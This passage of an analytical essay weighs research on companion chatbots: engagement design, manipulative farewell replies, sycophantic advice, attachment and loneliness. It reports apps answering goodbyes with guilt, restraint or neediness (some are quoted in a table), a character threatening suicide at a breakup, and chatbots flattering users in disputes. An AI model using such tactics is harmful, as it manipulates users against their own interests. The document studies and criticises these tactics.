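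The daily rewards and purchase prompts are different because someone at the company had to build them, but the audit doesn't show what the designers intended or whether the features worked. Some of the counts also depend on judgement, since the annotators sometimes disagreed about where ordinary marketing becomes a dark pattern. The sessions were short, so they mainly show what a new user sees.

Replika is the most telling of the five because its leaders have said that they don't try to maximise engagement and that they want users to flourish among other people. The audit found that Replika offers daily rewards, tracks the user's relationship with their character through a level system, and shows a picture of that character behind the subscription offer. These features give people reasons to open the app every day and keep paying for it, but not necessarily to talk for longer. One would expect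 this from a company that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions.

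## Do people value the features that keep them talking?

The annotators in Rauh and colleagues' audit found that it can be hard to say when an engaging feature becomes manipulative. Knowing whether users value the feature helps. People may talk for longer because they enjoy the chatbot or because it makes leaving awkward, and the dashboard at Ruth's company would count the minutes the same way. Researchers have tried to distinguish these reasons by changing one feature of a chatbot and recording both what people did and how they felt.

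### What happens when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, although they could just close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. More than half of the longest conversations included one. An app can therefore detect from a goodbye that a user, often a keen one, is about to leave.

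To find out how apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app and checked the 1,200 replies for emotional manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the character would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

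At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The researchers report the average for these five apps, 37%. Including Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies, lowers the average to 31%.

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave. Results from the other five apps mildly support the view that how an app makes money matters. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements and averaged 43%, while Replika and Character.AI did not at the time and averaged 29%. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had also trained its chatbot to keep users chatting. Six apps are too few to settle the matter, and it is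 again unclear whether anyone designed these replies.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from both experiments.

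| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
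| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat. After the hint, people sent 14 times more messages than after the neutral farewell, but they chatted for only 82 seconds longer.

Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how enjoyable continuing the conversation seemed. The hint kept people talking mainly by making them curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

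De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, which a dashboard would record as engagement. Many people were polite about leaving, even when Jessie had claimed to grab them by the arm. After repeated pleas, one participant assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

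### When session length and retention disagree

The restraint reply kept people in the chat 47 seconds longer than the neutral one, but raised their stated intention to quit from 46 to 74. A team that judged an A/B test by session length would keep this reply even though it would probably lower retention.

Retention matters far more to the company's income than extra minutes of chat. Suppose Ruth's chatbot tries to restrain her from leaving once a night for thirty nights, and she stays 47 seconds longer each time. That adds about 24 minutes a month. If advertisers paid 15 cents per hour of use, the company would gain 6 cents a month, before computing costs. With a monthly profit of $6 and churn of 10%, her lifetime value is $60, and a rise in churn to 10.1% would cancel the gain. Under a flat fee, the extra minutes would bring in no money. This supports the companies' claim that treating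 users in ways they dislike is unprofitable.

The hint kept people longest without raising their intention to quit, although readers found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tested all five replies on both length of stay and intention to quit would probably discard the restraint and keep the hint. Selecting for retention can therefore remove crude manipulation but leave a subtler kind in place.

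These ratings are weak evidence of what customers would do, since participants read a single exchange on an app that didn't exist. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) instead interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman told a character on Character.AI that she wanted to break up, and it replied with a threat of suicide. She left and said she was now scared to try another AI relationship, so the industry seems to have lost a customer because of the reply.

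Another woman, whose position was close to Ruth's, decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The remaining obstacle was its farewell, which she said "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When a third participant mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and public posts about relationships with chatbots, so these cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

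### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Psychologists distinguish liking, which is enjoying an experience, from wanting, which is being driven to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can want something they no longer enjoy much, such as checking their phone. If this happens with chatbots, people could keep coming back to one they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues designed their four-week trial to track both liking and wanting.

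The researchers compared versions of the same chatbot that differed in how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector" on many pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. This vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model toward relationship-seeking replies. At a chosen layer, the altered model replaces its list *h* with *h* + *λv*, where *v* is the steering vector. Its replies become warmer when *λ* is positive and colder when *λ* is negative.

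The trial used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and varied its warmth through five values of *λ* from −1 to 1. At the warm end, the chatbot expressed emotions, joked and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal. In simulated tests, asking the steered model to change its manner had little effect, so participants were unlikely to undo the treatment.

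The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half British politics. After each of the twenty weekday conversations, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. These ratings measure liking and are not engagement metrics, because the researchers had set the length and number of conversations in advance.

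After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Over the month, they found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. A company that chose between these chatbots on first impressions would overestimate how much people would keep liking the warm one.

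To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants each Friday how strongly they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. This separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Over the month it was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Participants felt less understood by the chatbot over the same weeks. At the end of the month, those who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

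Averages can hide different patterns, so the researchers also looked at how each person's ratings changed.

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the chatbot more, sadder when conversations ended | 45% |
| Liked it less, sadder | 23% |
| Liked it less, less sad | 18% |
| Liked it more, less sad | 14% |

The largest group grew fonder of the chatbot and missed it more, which fits the companies' account. The 23% who liked it less but missed it more fit the critics' account, and Kirk and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate is one more for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

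I'd be cautious about the 23%, though.

 

The researchers sorted people only by whether their ratings tended to rise or fall, so a very small change could put someone in this group. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, and being sad that something is ending isn't the same as craving it. The researchers also measured wanting with only a single self-reported answer.

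The trial included one test of attachment that didn't rely on self-report. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it, and the odds were about twice as high as among people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once. However, participants with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones. This suggests that attachment may grow with repeated use, but gives less support to the claim that warmth causes it.

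Participants found the moderately warm version (*λ* = 0.5) most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version (*λ* = 1) did worse on both measures. A company that tuned its chatbot to users' ratings would therefore probably stop well short of constant declarations of affection. That is only partly reassuring, because participants also most missed the version they liked best. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was about as warm as *λ* = 0.28, so companies could still raise ratings by adding warmth.

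### Advice that takes the user's side

A feature can also be popular because it spares users something unpleasant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot tells people in a dispute that they are right. Across 11 models, they found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

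In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the paper's earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

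People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. In two further experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and agreement reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

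Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable chatbot. In the experiment with real conflicts, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "fair" or "objective", and participants mentioned objectivity about as often with either chatbot. This supports the critics' premise that users can't easily tell whether a chatbot has resolved their problem or only made them feel better.

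A user's need for help with a quarrel ends if the quarrel is resolved. If she has fallen out with her sister, a chatbot that takes her side may make her feel better that evening but less likely to call her sister. A company that measured ratings or users' intention to return would prefer that chatbot. But Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to make amends, not whether quarrels lasted longer. Making amends isn't always the right outcome. In the experiment with real conflicts, the researchers didn't establish who was at fault, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

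The comparison may also overstate how attractive agreement is in practice, because the alternative was a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly, which few people would choose to use again. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People reasonably want to be understood, but their choice isn't evidence that the agreeable chatbot gave better advice.

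The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, who either had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with one of the three chatbots or had none. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people and felt no better understood by them. The researchers had classed the satisfaction measure as exploratory. They had also chosen dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so everyday conversations might have less effect.

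### Enjoyment and need

Some people use chatbots for enjoyment, and for them enjoyment is the need to be met. Someone who opens Character.AI for a detective story may like a character's hint that there is one more thing to tell, as readers like a cliffhanger. The same hint is harder to justify when it delays someone who has said she is going to bed. In the experiments with Jessie, the hint didn't make continuing seem any more enjoyable, so it offered people little even as entertainment.

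For a lonely or troubled user, enjoyment is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is helping. The suggestion that Ruth try a choir might have been the message she enjoyed least that week. Participants in the four-week trial felt better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over time and did not lead to better emotional or social health. Those who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations may have replaced something more useful, since people who had them did about as well as people in the parallel study who talked to the chatbot only once.

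The farewell experiments and the studies of sycophantic advice provide less evidence about needs. De Freitas and colleagues measured use, feelings and intentions, but not whether staying longer made anyone's life better or worse. Their results show that use can rise without enjoyment, though they don't show that the people who stayed had a need that the chatbot left unmet.

None of these researchers asked people to choose again after learning how a feature had affected them, which would be the best test of whether they value it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that making sycophancy visible might change users' trust, but they didn't test this. Even informed answers could depend on the question, because a person can value a product and still want to stop using it. One of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, a 20-year-old autistic man, said his companion was worth the $40 he paid because it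 helped his mental health. It claimed to be autistic too, and to have had similar trouble with its family. He also said that he had wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid, but the lifelike movements of its characters drew him back.

### Paid participants and short exposure

Most of these participants were doing a paid task, not looking for company. De Freitas and colleagues paid them $3 for the session with Jessie, and some may have answered her last message out of a sense of duty. But those who received the neutral farewell left after 16 seconds on average, so they evidently felt free to go. The researchers also paid 17 cents for each extra minute, but didn't tell participants about this beforehand. Some tactics may even have looked weaker than they are because participants had no real relationship with Jessie. Guilt had no effect on people who had known her for fifteen minutes, but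 it might affect someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

Paying participants is a larger problem for the four-week trial. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who began the conversations took part in the final session. By contrast, in Baumel and colleagues' study of mental health apps, few users opened the apps a month after installing them. Without payment, many trial participants who had tired of the chatbot would presumably have left. The trial can therefore show that liking fades with repeated use, but not that people would go on using, or paying for, a chatbot they like less, which the critics' argument also requires.

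People who keep using a commercial companion are also a self-selected group. They may enjoy it more than the average trial participant did, or be more prone to attachment, and the trials can't show which. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects of agreement were concentrated among people with weak social ties, but they too recruited from the general population, where few people rely on a chatbot every night.

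The studies were short as well. Cheng and colleagues observed one conversation per person, and a friend might have given the other side of the story afterward. Other studies lasted three or four weeks, which is still brief compared with the ten months that an average subscriber stays with the soothing chatbot in the worked example. Longer exposure could weaken the effects as the novelty wears off, or strengthen them. Separation distress was still rising when the four-week trial ended, and so was the feeling of being understood by the agreeable chatbot after three weeks.

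Companies could answer some of these questions by studying users who aren't paid to take part. Ruth's company could randomly vary how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye, compare cancellations over six months, and ask the people who cancelled whether they still needed the chatbot.

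## Do chatbots relieve loneliness for long?

A chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness, as researchers have shown in experiments lasting from fifteen minutes to a week. In trials lasting two to four weeks, they have mostly found no lasting drop in loneliness. For longer periods, nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, which can't easily separate a chatbot's effect on its users from their reasons for using it.

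### Fifteen minutes to a week

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of relief. In one experiment, American adults rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending fifteen minutes on a single activity.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
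| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the spread of people's scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The chatbot helped about as much as a stranger did, and by this standard neither helped much. The experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot relieves loneliness better than watching videos, because the drop in loneliness after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance in a very small group. About half of the people recruited failed a question about the instructions and were excluded, but including them gave similar results.

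The chatbot's manner clearly affected loneliness in a larger experiment, in which 1,381 people each talked to one of three chatbots that ran on the same GPT-4 model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. It hardly changed with a basic bot that would only do arithmetic, convert units and help with grammar. The companion's advantage had an effect size of 0.38 over the assistant and 0.50 over the basic bot, and came mostly from people feeling heard. The assistant's instructions to avoid personal conversation probably made it colder than ChatGPT usually is, so general assistants may relieve loneliness more than this result suggests.

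De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week. One group chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group did not chat and rated their loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. Loneliness fell after the chat every day, and it fell most on the first day.

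The relief didn't build up over the week, though. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups at about the same rate, with the control group's average dropping from 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have made people feel cared for. Chatbot users therefore seem to have started each daily chat about as lonely as people who had no chatbot.

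The number of messages sent was a weak guide to the daily relief, since people who sent ten more messages had a drop in loneliness about 0.8 points larger. (They may have sent more because the chat was going well.)

### Two to four weeks

Over two weeks, texting with a stranger eased loneliness more than chatting with a chatbot did. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students in Canada to one of three daily tasks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

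Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who talked to a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's users reported less negative feeling after their chats than the journal writers did after writing, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the journal writers.

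The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students expressed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other, and Li thinks that people may need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the human group had swapped contact details by the end.

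Students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study, and few kept talking to the chatbot, Sam. Retention would therefore have correctly identified the human partner as more helpful than Sam. This gives some support to the companies' view that people return to what helps them, but the students had other students to turn to, and a housebound person might have kept using Sam.

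The trial has some weaknesses. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, so they weren't quite strangers, and most of the students weren't very lonely at the start. Each group had only about 100 people, so the researchers could also have missed an effect as small as the daily relief in the one-week experiment.

Other trials of similar length had similar results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who talked to Replika for three weeks with people who played word games, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no psychosocial benefit after four weeks. These results count against expecting companion chatbots either to do quick damage or to cure loneliness.

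*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the trials with American involvement. The trial doesn't really show that chatbots cause harm, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. A team from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, exchanging over 300,000 messages. The team varied whether people typed to it, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an engaging one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

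The evidence of harm comes from comparing people who used the chatbot more each day with those who used it less. The heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and a lonely person has more reason to keep talking.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning some people to give up AI for two weeks, and those people became slightly less lonely. But most of them had been using ChatGPT for productivity, so the result may have little relevance to people who use a companion because they have nobody else.

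### A chatbot built for treatment

Results from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed to treat mental illness, suggest that a chatbot's benefits can last for weeks. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) compared 106 adults who were given Therabot with 104 who were put on a waiting list. Participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, depression scores had fallen after four weeks by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points.

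These effects are large, at more than 0.8 on the scale where a companion's daily relief scored 0.2. Some of the difference may come from attention and hope, because people on a waiting list get neither. The people Heinz and colleagues studied also had serious symptoms, so they had more room to improve than the students did. Heinz and colleagues measured depression rather than loneliness, and someone can recover from depression and still be socially isolated.

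Therabot is some evidence that a chatbot can resolve users' needs. Its users spent a little over six hours with it on average. Character.AI says its average user spends 80 minutes a day on the app, and at that rate they would pass Therabot's total within five days. A team that judged the two products by hours of use would rank Character.AI well above Therabot.

### Why surveys can't show which came first

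Keeping people in a randomised trial for a year is difficult, so researchers studying longer-term effects mostly survey people who already use chatbots. These people already differed from non-users before they started using chatbots.

Suppose a companion chatbot lowers every user's loneliness by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Users start at 60, because loneliness is why they signed up, and everyone else is at 40. A survey will then find users at 55 and non-users at 40, which will make a helpful product look harmful. This is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use but the survey results make it look as if chatbot use leads to loneliness.

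*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known studies of companion users, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. About 12% of the users said companionship was their main reason for using the app, and their well-being was about half a standard deviation lower than other users'. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively and those who confided in it most. Across users in general, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being.

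People with smaller social networks were also more likely to have come for companionship, as one would expect if lonely people seek out chatbots, but the link was weak. Someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller was about 3 percentage points more likely to give companionship as the main reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect in its headline, but a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish users whom the app made lonelier from users who were already lonely when they started using it.

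Users' stated reasons for using the app were also a poor guide to how they used it. Just over half described their chatbot as a companion, using words like "friend" or "partner", including nearly half of those whose main stated reason was something other than companionship. A company that sorted users by stated reason into those seeking entertainment and those seeking company would misclassify many of them.

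Survey results elsewhere differ even in the direction of the association. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a paper on AI companions and psychological needs, cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher well-being than others, especially among very lonely people. Like the American survey, the Japanese study doesn't prove that companions caused the difference in well-being. Lonely people who take up a new technology may already be more hopeful or energetic than those who don't.

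### Following the same people for a year

Surveying the same people several times lets researchers see whether a change in chatbot use comes before or after a change in loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered every time, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially, which included asking it for advice on life decisions.

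People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next survey, four months later. People who had increased their use also tended to feel more isolated by the following survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about equally large. He warned against calling the pattern a spiral, since something else in people's lives might be causing both the isolation and the chatbot use.

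The result also depended on how the researchers measured loneliness, since they had used a single question about isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more didn't go on to feel significantly less connected. The evidence is therefore stronger that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against drawing strong conclusions.

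Even when heavier chatbot use comes before greater loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose the only colleague who eats lunch with Ruth leaves in September. She talks to her chatbot more in October, and by January she is lonelier because she has spent months eating lunch alone. The surveys would show heavier use followed by greater loneliness, even though the chatbot might have had no effect on her loneliness or might have eased it. Folk and Dunn asked about moves, breakups and other major events to reduce this problem, but people are unlikely to count a colleague's departure as a major event.

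### What the Character.AI follow-up found

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team that surveyed Character.AI users, surveyed 1,182 users, 439 of whom responded again about twelve months later. It concludes that sustained companionship with chatbots goes with lower well-being, mainly because people who keep it up spend less time with other people, but the evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

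The researchers found no significant direct link between how intensively people used chatbots at the start and their well-being a year later, after adjusting for earlier well-being and later use. The same was true of using chatbots for companionship and of confiding in them. They did find indirect associations, which they calculated by multiplying the strengths of two links.

The first link is between early and later use. People who began one standard deviation above average in intensity tended to be about 0.4 standard deviations above average a year later. The second link is between later use and well-being at that time. It must be about −0.07, because Zhang and colleagues report an indirect association of about −0.03, which is the product of the two links (0.4 × −0.07). So people who started as heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the end felt very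 slightly worse. The difference is a few hundredths of a point on the study's seven-point scale of well-being.

The role of other people can be calculated in the same way. Users who were one standard deviation higher in intensity at the end reported spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives about −0.02.

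Each of those second links compares answers from the same questionnaire, so reverse causation is possible again. A user who is having a bad month may see fewer friends and chat more as a result. The researchers asked about time with people only in the final survey, so they can't show that it fell for anyone. When they replaced later use in their calculations with a simulated mixture of early and later use, the association with well-being stayed negative but shrank as they gave early use more weight. One would expect this shrinkage if low spirits and heavy use mostly occur at the same time, without one gradually leading to the other.

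Almost two thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who did answer had begun the year with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically as far as possible.

### Users who say the benefit lasts

Many users are sure that their companion has helped them. De Freitas and colleagues collected app-store reviews and found that about a fifth of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned it gave the app 4.7 stars on average, against 4.0 for the rest. These reviews show little about how long the benefit lasts. One reviewer of another app wrote "I just started and I already feel less lonely", and people for whom the benefit wore off may never have come back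 to say so.

Chatbots don't always disappoint people who use them for longer. The article *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a study in which Skjuve and colleagues followed users of a social chatbot over time. These users reported growing trust and a sense that the chatbot knew them as individuals. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* summarises a study of students who used chatbots built on GPT-3. Some said they felt supported and less lonely, though they also worried about privacy and about relying on the chatbot too much.

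Such accounts deserve some weight, since only the user knows how lonely she feels. But they come from people who stayed with a product long enough to be interviewed about it. A user who feels better every evening could sincerely say that her companion has helped her for a year, but the two-week trial shows that a chatbot can improve a user's moods without making her less lonely.

The trials also leave out the people a companion chatbot might help most, because neither the students nor the adults recruited online were especially isolated. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn, who worked on both the student trial and the year-long survey, says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Comparing chatbots to chips, she advises, "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them". The fifteen-minute experiment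 gives this some support, since people who did nothing became lonelier.

A devoted chatbot user isn't necessarily addicted. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof that people become attached to chatbots in the way a child is attached to a parent, or that heavy use is a distinct addiction, though later research may find either. For now, long hours of use and sadness at losing a companion don't establish that a user has lost control of her use, much less that her need is unmet.

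### Whether heavy users are those whose needs persist

A chatbot might resolve loneliness by helping someone deal with other people, and some encouraging evidence supports this. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026) asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The preparation took one session and is close to what Ruth's chatbot did when it suggested the choir. However, the experimenters did not measure whether people formed friendships.

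Most companion chatbots aren't designed to be useful in this way, and their heaviest users seem to include many people whose loneliness persists. On Character.AI, people who came for company and used the app intensively had lower well-being than those who came for other reasons. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, heavy users were lonelier. Neither finding applies to heavy users in general, since people who chat for hours because they like making up stories may be content.

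Three quarters of those who answered the follow-up were still using chatbots after a year. For a user whose intensity at the start was one standard deviation above average, the researchers' estimate implies a chance of about 86%. But users who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than those who had come for something else, which is surprising if unmet need keeps lonely people subscribed.

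Folk and Dunn's better-supported finding, that people use chatbots more as they become lonelier, is more helpful to the critics. It means people probably also use chatbots less as they become less lonely, which is the critics' first premise, although the researchers didn't test that separately. A company that sells companionship would then lose some use whenever its users became less lonely, even if the cause was a new job or a talkative neighbour rather than the chatbot.

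The Character.AI follow-up doesn't show how often that happens. By the end of the year, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues counted their later use as zero, whatever their reasons for stopping.

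## What dating apps show

People often leave a dating app because they have found a partner. A couple who stay together usually stop paying, so the company loses two customers at once. No other maker of a widely used product is in a position so close to that of a chatbot company whose users are lonely. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2019) describes the conflict of interest: the better a dating site matches its users, the fewer single people it has left to serve.

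Several economic models of this conflict differ on whether a company gains by matching people badly. The answer depends mainly on how the company charges, whether well-matched couples stay together longer than badly matched ones, and whether users have alternatives to the app.

### The most profitable date

Abeliuk and colleagues score each match from 0 to 1 according to how well it suits the user. They assume that nobody returns to a site after a match worth 0, because the site is useless, or after a match worth 1, because the search is over. People are most likely to return after a match in between. In one version of the model, the chance of returning after a match of quality *u* is *u*(1 − *u*), which peaks at 25% when *u* is 0.5. A site designed to maximize returning users will therefore offer mediocre matches.

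Competition raises the most profitable match quality. Suppose that a user who wants to date again returns to the same site with probability *u* and otherwise tries a rival, and that only 1% of users who have left for a rival come back in each period. The most profitable quality then rises from 0.5 to about 0.9, because many customers now leave after a mediocre date. The fewer users come back from rivals, the closer the most profitable quality gets to 1.

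The researchers also ran an experiment in which slot machines represented partners. In each of ten rounds, participants could keep their machine, ask for a new one, or take a safe payoff and stop. One algorithm assigned machines to maximise participants' winnings, and another to maximise requests for a new machine. Under the second algorithm, people won slightly less on average than they would have with randomly assigned machines. A slot machine is a crude substitute for a partner, but the result suggests that an algorithm built to bring people back can leave them worse off than random assignment would.

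### When delay pays

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models a dating company that has no competitors and knows how desirable each user is. In each period, the company collects a fee or shows advertisements, then introduces each user to one person. If both accept, they leave together for good. Desirable people gain most from being paired with each other, so users as a group do best when the company pairs people of similar desirability.

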